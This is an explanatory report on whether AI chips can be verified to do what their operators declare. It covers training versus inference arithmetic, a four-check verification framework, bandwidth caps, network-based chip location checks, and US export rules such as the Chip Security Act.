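# Can AI chips be verified to be doing what their operators declare?

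## What would a verifier be checking?

AI compute verification is a young research field that studies how one party can check what another party's AI chips are doing. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor built to run the large matrix calculations of AI quickly. Companies connect chips into clusters so that thousands can work on one job, and house the clusters in data centres, buildings that supply power and cooling. Chip models differ widely in speed, so analysts often measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of a single H100.

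AI chips are mostly used for training or inference. Training is computation that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a customer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that inference involves no backpropagation (the backward pass that works out how each weight should change) and no weight updates. The same chips can do both, as well as other computation such as weather simulation. A workload is a particular program running with its data on a set of chips.

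The operator is the company or state that runs the chips. It declares what hardware it has or what that hardware computed, and the verifier checks whether the declaration is true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed framework for the problem, calls the operator the "Prover", a term from computer security. In this framework, the verifier could be a government body or a third party, and nuclear arms control has examples of both. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly.

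An operator might declare a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and state that the chips only serve customers. A regulator, a rival government, or a competitor that has accepted the same limits might have a stake in whether that is true.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Baker and colleagues counted only a handful of papers explicitly about verifying frontier AI between 2023 and 2025. In 2026, people inside the industry began asking for such checks. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems might soon do most AI research,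 and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems building their own successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The outline would let the government block unsafe models and might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop the next, according to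 Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Neither the letter nor the outline is mainly about chips, but an argument by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, connects them to chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that an operator can get round almost any limit on AI development, such as an order not to train a certain model, by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. On this view, nearly every proposal short of switching the chips off needs a check on what chips exist and what they are doing, even if the proposal never mentions computing power.

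The argument is strongest against operators prepared to cheat in secret, and it is fair to ask how common they would be. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, judged that enforcement within one country may already be feasible through the threat of legal action. It was less hopeful about enforcement between countries. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to resort to large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, so an agreement meant to pace AI development could end up pausing it. By what IFP calls an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology that might make narrower measures possible.

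### Hardware, computation, purpose

The operator of the 100,000-chip site has made three separate claims: the site has 100,000 H100-equivalents, they ran inference and no training, and the inference was for customers.

Evidence for an operator's claim about its hardware does little to support its claim about what that hardware is computing. An inspector who counts every chip at a site learns how much the site could compute, but not whether the chips are training a new model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat locating chips and verifying that known chips are not doing a large training run as separate policy goals. The second builds on the first and needs its own methods, most of which they considered years of research away from use.

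A verifier might also need to check what a computation is for. A model performs the same kind of arithmetic, possibly with the same weights, whether it is writing code for a paying customer or for its developer's next training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises this problem for agreements that would permit inference but forbid certain research. If the chips run a model capable of the forbidden research, someone has to check that nobody is using it for that research. A complete record would include the prompts and answers, which might reveal the purpose, but the verifier would then be reading customers' text and would still have to find out who the customers are. Lifland mentions the awkward case in which a publicly sold model does AI research for an outside account and the results then get back to the company.

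Companies also don't necessarily keep the two kinds of work on separate machines. Anthropic runs its computing as a single shared resource, and serving customers took at most 27% of it in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The imagined site is a simpler case because it sets aside 100,000 chips for customers.

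### What operators would have to declare

The simplest declaration is "inference only." *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes an agreement built around it, under which chips may run existing models but may not do large-scale training. Because this declaration is about computation, a verifier who could reliably tell training from inference would not need to know how the models' outputs were used.

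Other proposals would allow training up to a set total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. It would also require clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in monitored facilities, whose operators would declare their workloads.

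Some arithmetic shows how tight the upper limit is. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak, in the number format common in training. Assume a utilisation of 40%, meaning that the workload gets 40% of that peak in practice. Then the whole imagined site delivers

100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

and reaches 10^24 FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. A thousand of its chips, one in every hundred, would get there in 29 days. A verifier of this treaty could not be content with knowing that the site *mostly* serves customers.

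A cap on research allows some of the restricted work, but compliance is harder to verify because it depends on what each experiment is for. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies use no more than 15% of their computing for research into making models more capable, and move the rest to uses such as serving customers and safety research. A company would have to declare which experiments were for capabilities and which were for safety, and the two kinds may look much alike from the outside.

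Rules about when a model may be used can also require a verifier to check what it is used for. Lifland notes that checking that a company is holding a new model back from internal use means making sure that none of its internal workloads runs it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that Amodei's waiting period exempts safety work. Finding the new model running on the company's chips therefore would not show whether the company had broken the rule until someone established what the work was.

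Other rules concern the model or the data. Baker and colleagues list many of these. For example, a developer might have to test its most powerful models for dangerous abilities at regular intervals, filter certain inputs to the models it deploys, or give foreign users the outputs of the particular model they were promised. They observe that much of the work is the same for all of these rules, because a verifier must identify which models, data and code the chips actually used before it can run whatever test the rule requires.

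### Four checks, and why all four are needed

Baker and colleagues started from an International Atomic Energy Agency framework and modified it to make it logically coherent. Their version covers "large-scale" use of AI chips, meaning an amount of computing that thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. They leave out smaller uses, partly because policing them would mean intruding on ordinary computers. They account for computing rather than another ingredient of AI because electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space to find.

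Within that scope the verifier has four things to establish. The example violations are for the 100,000-chip site.

| Label | What the verifier must establish | How the operator could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses are described accurately | It reports that 5,000 chips served customers in May, when they were training a model |
| 1.B | Declared uses obey the rule | It truthfully reports serving a model that skipped a required safety test |
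| 2.A | Declared clusters have no undeclared uses | It lists 5,000 chips as idle and trains on them |
| 2.B | There are no undeclared clusters | It keeps 5,000 more chips in a warehouse, or in an unlisted hall of the same building |

These four are enough to show that every large-scale use of AI chips complies with the rule. If the operator declared the use, then by 1.A the description is true and by 1.B what it describes is permitted, so the use complies. An undeclared use would have to run either on a declared cluster, which 2.A rules out, or on an undeclared one, which 2.B rules out.

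The argument fails if any one of the four is missing. A verifier who confirms that every entry in the operator's log is accurate and permitted has established 1.A and 1.B, but still doesn't know whether the operator left work out of the log. The usual approach to 2.A is compute accounting, which means checking that the declared workloads add up to all the computing the hardware could have done. This works only for hardware the verifier knows about.

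The deduction is valid, but a verifier will never be certain of the premises, and Baker and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence might be deemed enough. The framework also handles only rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code. At the imagined site, "no training" is such a rule, but "customers only" becomes one only when somebody has defined a customer in terms of accounts, prompts and outputs. That definition can be wrong even if the checking is perfect.

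An operator can choose how to cheat, so the chance of detection is roughly the verifier's chance of catching the violation it detects least reliably. Suppose a verifier would catch a false description 95% of the time, a forbidden but declared use 90%, an undeclared use of known chips 90%, and a hidden cluster 20%. An operator that wants to avoid detection will build the hidden cluster, and the verifier will have a 20% chance of catching it. Raising the other three figures to 99% would not change that.

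This is a good test for any single technology. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which uses the same numbering, proposes a device that would capture traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world for later checking. It is aimed at 1.A and 2.A. Traffic from a cluster in a warehouse elsewhere would not pass through the device, so the 20% would not change even if the device worked perfectly.

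Baker and colleagues qualify the weakest-link rule in two ways. First, ways of cheating differ in cost, and an operator may accept a higher risk of detection to avoid the expense of building a secret site. Second, and more troublesome, small violations can add up. If a rule covers any use of 4,000 or more chips, and each check can detect only violations of at least that size, an operator could hide 3,000 chips' worth of training among its declared machines and another 3,000 in a warehouse. Neither check would detect a violation, but the operator would have 6,000 chips doing forbidden work.

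They suggest adding a buffer by making each check more sensitive than the rule requires. If an operator can spread 4,000 chips over two routes, at least one route must carry 2,000 or more, so each check has to be able to detect 2,000. Over all four routes the figure falls to 1,000, or 1% of the imagined site. Verification methods often rely on random samples and approximate measurements, and Baker and colleagues warn that this may make small violations hard to tell from statistical noise.

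## Why can the same chips do both permitted and prohibited work?

An operator could switch the 100,000-chip site from serving customers to training a model by loading different software. The same chips would work because training consists almost entirely of multiplying large matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), which inference also does.

### Forward, backward, update

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chip turns each token into a list of numbers, each layer of the model multiplies that list by matrices of weights, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. This computation is called a forward pass. To answer a customer, the chip runs a forward pass over the prompt, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another pass. The chip does about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so a forward pass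 takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token.

Training begins with the same forward pass, on text where the next token is already known. The error is the difference between the prediction and the actual next token. The backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to that error, starting from the last layer. Suppose a layer multiplied its input matrix X by its weights W, and the error signal G comes back from the layer above. The chip then computes two more matrix products, one to calculate how this layer's weights should change and one to pass the error signal to the layer below.

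| Step | Main operation | FLOP per weight per token | Part of inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | X × W | 2 | Yes |
| Backward pass, change needed in the weights (the gradient) | X (transposed) × G | 2 | No |
| Backward pass, error signal for the layer below | G × W (transposed) | 2 | No |
| Weight update | Simple arithmetic on each weight, once per batch | Close to 0 | No |

"Transposed" means that rows and columns are swapped. The backward pass therefore takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the same ratio. In total, training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token. The weight update is the only step that isn't mainly matrix multiplication. It happens once per batch, which can contain millions of tokens, so it adds almost nothing to the total, though it may leave a trace in the chips'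 power draw.

A chip multiplies by a matrix of weights in the same way as it multiplies by a matrix of errors. Training differs from inference in the memory and communication around the multiplications. Training has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass needs them, along with the gradients and some running averages. Chips that process different parts of a batch also have to combine their gradients before they update the weights. Most proposals for limiting what the hardware can do try to use one of these differences.

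### A day at the 100,000-chip site

The H100's peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but usable for serving and for some training, it rises to 1.979 × 10^15. At 35% utilisation the site delivers

100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 6.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

which over 86,400 seconds comes to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

For a model with 100 billion active weights (those it uses for each token), inference takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the site could process 30 trillion tokens in a day. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or a day and a half of the site's time. That amount of text is realistic, since the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI. The training run would use nine times the computing that the draft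 treaty on superintelligence would allow for one run.

The 35% figure used for both jobs is too high for inference. When a model reads a prompt, the chip can process many tokens at once, using each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. When the model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the weights again for each token. The chip can use each fetch for several customers' answers, but its arithmetic units still spend much of their time waiting for data. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory speed, rather than arithmetic, as the main constraint in most systems that serve language models.

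Throughputs that Scher and Thiergart took from Meta's paper on its 405-billion-weight model Llama 3.1 give an estimate of the gap. In training, 128 H100s processed about 131,000 tokens every 6.2 seconds, or 40% of their 16-bit peak. A group of 16 chips read prompts at about 5,000 tokens per second, or 25% of peak, and wrote answers at about 1,000 tokens per second, or 5%. At those rates the imagined site would read 11 trillion tokens a day or write about 2 trillion, against the 30 trillion above. These are 2024 figures from a small group of chips, and Scher and Thiergart warn that throughput per chip probably changes in larger groups. Various techniques also speed up writing. Still, 30 trillion looks closer to an upper limit than to the output a real site would achieve.

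In compute accounting, two trillion written tokens account for only about 7% of the 6 × 10^24 FLOP, though an honest operator might have nothing else to declare. But an operator that found a way to write the same answers on half the chips could use the other 50,000 to finish the 15-trillion-token training run in three days, without changing the token count. A verifier therefore needs to know how fast the declared model could have run on those chips, which an operator has a reason to understate.

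The operator's own dashboard may not show what the chips are doing either. Nvidia's software defines "GPU utilization" as the share of time the chip was running any program at all. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer, an engineer from the image-generation company Krea described a dashboard that showed 100% during training even though the chips were not using their full arithmetic capacity.

### Training that is mostly inference

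Reinforcement learning makes checking for a backward pass, the test suggested by the step-by-step comparison, much less useful. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from how well its attempts score. Developers rely on it to improve models' reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning loop. The current model receives a batch of tasks and writes several answers to each. A checker scores the answers, for example by running the code they contain. The training software compares the scores, updates the weights to make the better answers more likely, and sends the new weights back to the chips that write answers for the next batch.

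Only the update requires a backward pass. The same inference software that companies use to serve customers writes the answers, which usually takes up most of each step. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the step. They measured 49% and 58% themselves, on workloads with shorter answers.

Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per weight and the backward pass takes 4, so if every answer goes into the update, writing makes up at most a third of the run's arithmetic. It takes most of the time because memory limits its speed. The share of the run that counts as "training" would therefore be quite different if a rule counted FLOP instead of chip-hours, and a treaty that caps training FLOP has to specify whether writing the answers counts towards the cap.

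Operators can also put the two halves of the loop on separate machines. A run in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used 16 chips to write answers and 8 to update the weights. Epoch AI describes a larger run, INTELLECT-2, for which the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines over the internet. The machines writing answers used four times as much computing as those doing the training, partly because the system discarded groups of answers that the model could learn nothing from.

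At that ratio, all 100,000 chips at the imagined site could generate answers for a model whose weights were updated on 25,000 chips somewhere else. The operator could truthfully declare "inference and no training" for every chip on the site, even though the site would be doing four-fifths of the work of training a model.

A verifier with enough access could look for signs of training. Gholipour and colleagues note that the training software needs the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose, which ordinary customers rarely need. Chips generating answers for training also keep receiving new weights, whereas a company may serve customers with the same weights for weeks. The new weights don't have to arrive on a strict schedule, though. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the answers can come from an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind, according to Epoch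 AI.

Neither clue helps if the operator generates text with a fixed model now and trains on it later. Scher and Thiergart write that producing such text could come to account for most of the cost of training. Generating the text is inference by any technical definition, and it becomes part of a training run only if someone later trains on the output. An "inference only" rule meant to cover this case therefore needs a provision about where outputs go.

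### Could chips be made unable to train?

Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, including Groq and the maker of the Sohu chip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Scher and Thiergart's report, discusses these chips in a later overview, *Summary*. MIRI thinks they would probably be inefficient at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, if they could do it at all. But a determined state might use them for it anyway. MIRI proposes chips designed specifically to prevent training, which would be much harder to build than chips that are merely bad at it.

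The table above shows why it is hard to build a chip that can run models but not train them. A chip that can multiply by any matrix in its memory can compute the backward pass used in training. A designer might instead stop the chip from changing the weights it holds, but operators regularly load new models, and the chip would need a way to distinguish a newly released model from the latest update in a secret training run. Fixing one model's weights permanently into the circuits would avoid that problem, but the chip would be useless once the model was out of date.

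Even a perfect inference-only chip could generate answers used in reinforcement learning. It also would not change the chips that operators already own, which Epoch AI estimated at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. Those chips would have to wear out or be checked in some other way before the new design could prevent much prohibited work.

Capping each chip's memory would make training more awkward but would not prevent it. One common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each weight, while inference needs one or two. A model with 100 billion weights in total therefore takes 1.6 terabytes to train this way and 100 to 200 gigabytes to run, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. But developers routinely split a model across many chips, and Epoch AI points out that this lets machines with little memory join a training run without limiting the size of the model. A cap would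 also hinder permitted work, since serving many customers at once takes a lot of memory too.

### Limiting the links between chips

Training and inference differ more in how much communication they require. When training uses many chips, each group of chips usually holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. The groups then combine their gradients, each of which contains one number for every weight. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a group of 128 H100s training Llama 3.1 405B would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. The same group running inference only has to pass tokens in and out, which takes at most about 85 kilobytes per second, a difference of a factor of 1.5 million.

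They propose letting the chips in each group, or "pod", communicate at full speed, while capping the links leaving the pod at about 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second. Text can get through at that rate, but gradients would take far too long. They assumed that a cheating operator could cut the communication needed for training by a factor of 10,000, and set the cap so that training across pods would still run about 100 times slower. They also considered an operator who splits the model's layers between pods instead of copying the model. Even with generous assumptions about compression, this method would process about 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

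A verifier could check such a limit without seeing any code, data or weights. Inspectors would examine the cabling, cameras would show whether anyone had altered it, and metal enclosures around the pods would block hidden radio links. Scher and Thiergart thought all this could be done in under two years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses building the check into the hardware. Chips would encrypt the traffic between them, which could help confirm which chips were connected and limit how many could join. This approach relies less on the cables and more on the chips' resistance to tampering.

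The wiring limits how many chips can work closely on one job, but even a single pod could reach the draft treaty's thresholds. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, a pod of 128 H100s would pass the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a little over two days and reach its ban at 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days. The imagined site has room for 781 such pods, so this limit would make one enormous training run very slow but leave the operator free to do hundreds of smaller ones.

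The cap of 1 megabit per second also makes it slow to load a model into the pod. Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that opens the fast link every 48 hours or so. Unless the equipment blocked outgoing traffic, an operator could use those openings to merge copies of a model trained separately in different pods. At Meta's pace, each copy would take about 28,000 training steps between openings. It is doubtful that merging would still work after so many steps, but a verifier would not want to depend on its failure. The cap may also shut out permitted services that produce images or video, which need far more bandwidth than text.

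### Training over slower links

How well these limits work depends on how much communication training needs. Much of the recent progress in reducing it builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the total change in its weights. Sharing every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 100, and developers can compress what remains.

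Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A simulation with eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for the conventional method. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), reports that models of up to 9 billion weights performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, and that one run mixed two generations of Google's TPU chips. A rule that applies only to sites full of identical new chips would miss such a run.

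Other developers have trained larger models over ordinary internet connections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at any one time, each typically using eight Nvidia B200 chips. They alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5% of the time computing. The model was broadly comparable to Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, and so well behind the frontier. But by the 6-FLOP rule, the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half of what the draft treaty would allow.

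Large companies may not need low-communication methods, since they can afford fast links between sites. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed it achieved in a single data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread over a dozen sites. A limit on the size of one site therefore now does little to limit the size of a training run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) observes that single large data centres had seemed a convenient target for regulation because they are easy to detect.

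Slow links still make training less efficient. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), a standard DiLoCo run that shared updates every 100 steps over 100-megabit links reached only 36% utilisation, and doubling the link speed raised that to 53%. Sharing every 500 steps raised utilisation on the slower links to 74%, but the model got worse at predicting text, with its perplexity rising from 18.65 to 22.67 (lower is better). Adding participants also makes training less efficient. By Epoch AI's reading of earlier results, going from one group to eight was like losing a third of the computing, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing.

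At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier runs. The computing they used was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. This should only partly reassure verifiers, because a state or large company trying to evade an agreement might already have the chips and need only the method for training over the internet.

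The 1-megabit cap is much stricter than any bandwidth limit in these runs. Lidin and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 110 megabits per second. But their method also compressed updates 146-fold from 32-bit numbers. If pods training Llama 3.1 405B used the same compression and shared updates every 500 steps, each pod would compute for 52 minutes and then need almost 25 hours to send its update. Training would be an estimated 29 times slower than without the cap, short of the 100-fold slowdown Scher and Thiergart were aiming for. Nobody has shown that this combination works at that size, and the perplexity figures suggest it would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

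A verifier could respond by lowering the cap, but not by much, because inference currently needs up to 85 of the 125 kilobytes per second. Compressing the text would allow a lower cap. Scher and Thiergart allowed 17 bits per token but think less than one would probably be enough.

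## What does knowing where the chips are establish?

A verifier needs a list of the hardware before it can do any compute accounting. A full hardware declaration for the 100,000-chip site would give the number of chips, the connections between them, and each chip's type, serial number, owner and location. The verifier can check each entry separately.

| Entry | How a verifier can check it | What a correct entry establishes |
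|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Manufacturer's records, inspection, or a signature from the chip itself | The peak speed and memory of each chip |
| Number | Count on site, compared with sales and customs records | The most computing the listed chips could do |
| Serial numbers | Random sample of chips, matched against the list | The listed chips exist, and no chip appears at two sites |
| Owner | Sales contracts and company registers | Who bought the chips and answers for them |
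| Site | Visits, cameras, live video or network reply times | Where the chips were at the time of the check |
| Connections | Tracing cables and inspecting network switches | How many chips can work closely on one job |

Manufacturers' records are useful because so few companies make AI chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because many small sites can now train a model together. Inspectors would locate each chip once, and cameras would then show whether any left. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a register for a possible agreement between the United States and China. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The essay compares these rules to American rules for medicines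 such as Xanax. Its guess is that they would add a few per cent to the price of a chip.

An inspector can check a list of 100,000 serial numbers by sampling it. If 1% of the entries were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false entry about 95% of the time. Picking entries from the list and asking to see those chips tests whether the declared chips exist. To test whether the operator left any chips off the list, the inspector should also pick chips from the racks and look them up, though this covers only the rooms the inspector can enter.

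On-site inspections take a lot of staff time. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar reviews checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its limits on chip exports, and suggests reserving on-site inspections for high-risk sales. A video walkthrough, in which an auditor tells someone at the site where to point the camera, is cheaper but easier to stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the limits, struggles to carry out its existing checks with a small budget and outdated technology. Blue Lantern, a State Department programme, is a precedent for following goods after sale. It checks American arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

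### An upper limit on computing

An accurate list gives a verifier an upper limit on how much the site could have computed. Running at its 8-bit peak for a whole 365-day year, one H100 can do

1.979 × 10^15 × 31,536,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

The draft treaty on superintelligence would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s would need a full year at peak speed to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Counting the chips at a site of that size or smaller is therefore enough to rule out a banned run within a year, whatever software the chips run, as long as the site is working alone.

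The 100,000-chip site could do the same amount of computing in 84 minutes. Counting its chips rules out very little, but it does let the verifier work out how much computing the operator has to account for with its declared workloads.

The limit is only as accurate as the figure for each chip's peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that H100-equivalents leave out memory speed, memory capacity and software, which also affect how useful a chip is. This omission matters more for comparing two countries' capacity than for setting an upper limit, because slow memory or poor software can only lower a chip's output from its peak.

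### How reply times limit distance

A verifier can also check a chip's location over the network, using a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place and a secret key stored inside the chip. The landmark sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it with its key and returns it. The landmark then checks the signature and records how long the reply took. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because nobody knows the number until the landmark sends it.

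Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within

5 × 200 km = 1,000 km

of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, that circle contains the data centres of Johor in neighbouring Malaysia, and also Jakarta in Indonesia. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, is almost 2,000 km away, so the reply rules out Hainan and mainland China. It doesn't establish which of the three nearby countries the chip is in. Placing a chip within 1 km would require a reply in 10 microseconds, and the landmark would practically have to be next door.

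A slow reply establishes much less about a chip's location. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply through fibre, but a chip in Johor with a congested connection could take just as long. Time spent signing the reply also counts, and each millisecond adds 100 km to the radius within which the chip could be. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second. This widens the radius for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km, which still doesn't reach Hainan.

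Strictly speaking, the test locates a chip's key rather than the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security issue, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before a treaty could rely on this method. Avellar is more optimistic, partly because a check can help export enforcement just by making smuggling more expensive, whereas Scher and Thiergart are considering governments with large budgets and a strong reason to cheat.

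Avellar notes that the method also reveals little during shipping and storage, because chips can't reply while they are in a crate. A chip that stops replying later might be broken, retired or somewhere it shouldn't be. The verifier needs a rule for such cases, and Avellar suggests a video or on-site inspection when there are anomalies.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The US Congress may soon require some form of location check for exported chips. A bipartisan group of eight representatives introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. A House committee approved a revised version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* page. If the bill becomes law, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad.

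The mechanism need not be a tracker, since Congress's budget office, the CBO (2026), also lists on-site audits and legal attestations as possibilities. A legal attestation is a formal statement by a company, so if the department accepted one, it would be taking the company's word under threat of punishment. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls the audits "periodic", which doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, and an operator who knows the date can prepare. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the wording does leave the department free to decide whether to order surprise visits.

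As of 5 December 2026, the bill is not law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed has agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the past half century.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But the company has since begun requiring some customers to use location software.

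Nvidia presented that software in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the health of chips, and stressed that the chips contain no tracking hardware. TechInformed, summarising a Reuters report, said the software could estimate which country a chip was in, partly from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. More than 100,000 chips were already using the service, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 15.7 million H100-equivalents for late 2025.

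The customer installs a small program on its machines, and the program sends Nvidia an inventory and readings such as power, temperature and errors. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects. Once a day, or on request, the service can also check a signed statement from each chip that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. This check works only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100s at the imagined site could appear in the inventory, but the service could not get a signed statement from them.

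Even on newer chips, the signed statement describes the chip and its configuration, and the other readings describe the machine's state. That may be enough for a BIS auditor checking for smuggling, but an auditor checking an "inference only" declaration would also need evidence about the code, data or weights.

### What a correct list leaves open

Even if the operator of the imagined site has filled in every entry correctly, the chips could be running any workload. A chip can sign a landmark's random number just as well during a training run as while serving customers.

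Export officials carry out end-use verification, but with a more modest aim. Avellar describes comparing a buyer's declared use with company records and other public information. This might raise questions about a furniture maker that ordered 10,000 AI chips. It does little to check an AI company's declared use, because training models and serving customers are both part of its ordinary business.

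A verifier who knows where chips are may still not know who is using them, because the owner can rent them over the internet to a company in another country. In The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), the fund manager Stephen Wu points out that chips can sit lawfully in Johor, Malaysia, while a customer in Shenzhen logs in. A location check would correctly place those chips in Malaysia, but the Chinese company could still train its model on them.

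A new US rule covers some of this renting. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, the rule applies worldwide and also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. It can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre later starts renting them to such a customer. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership and treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign.

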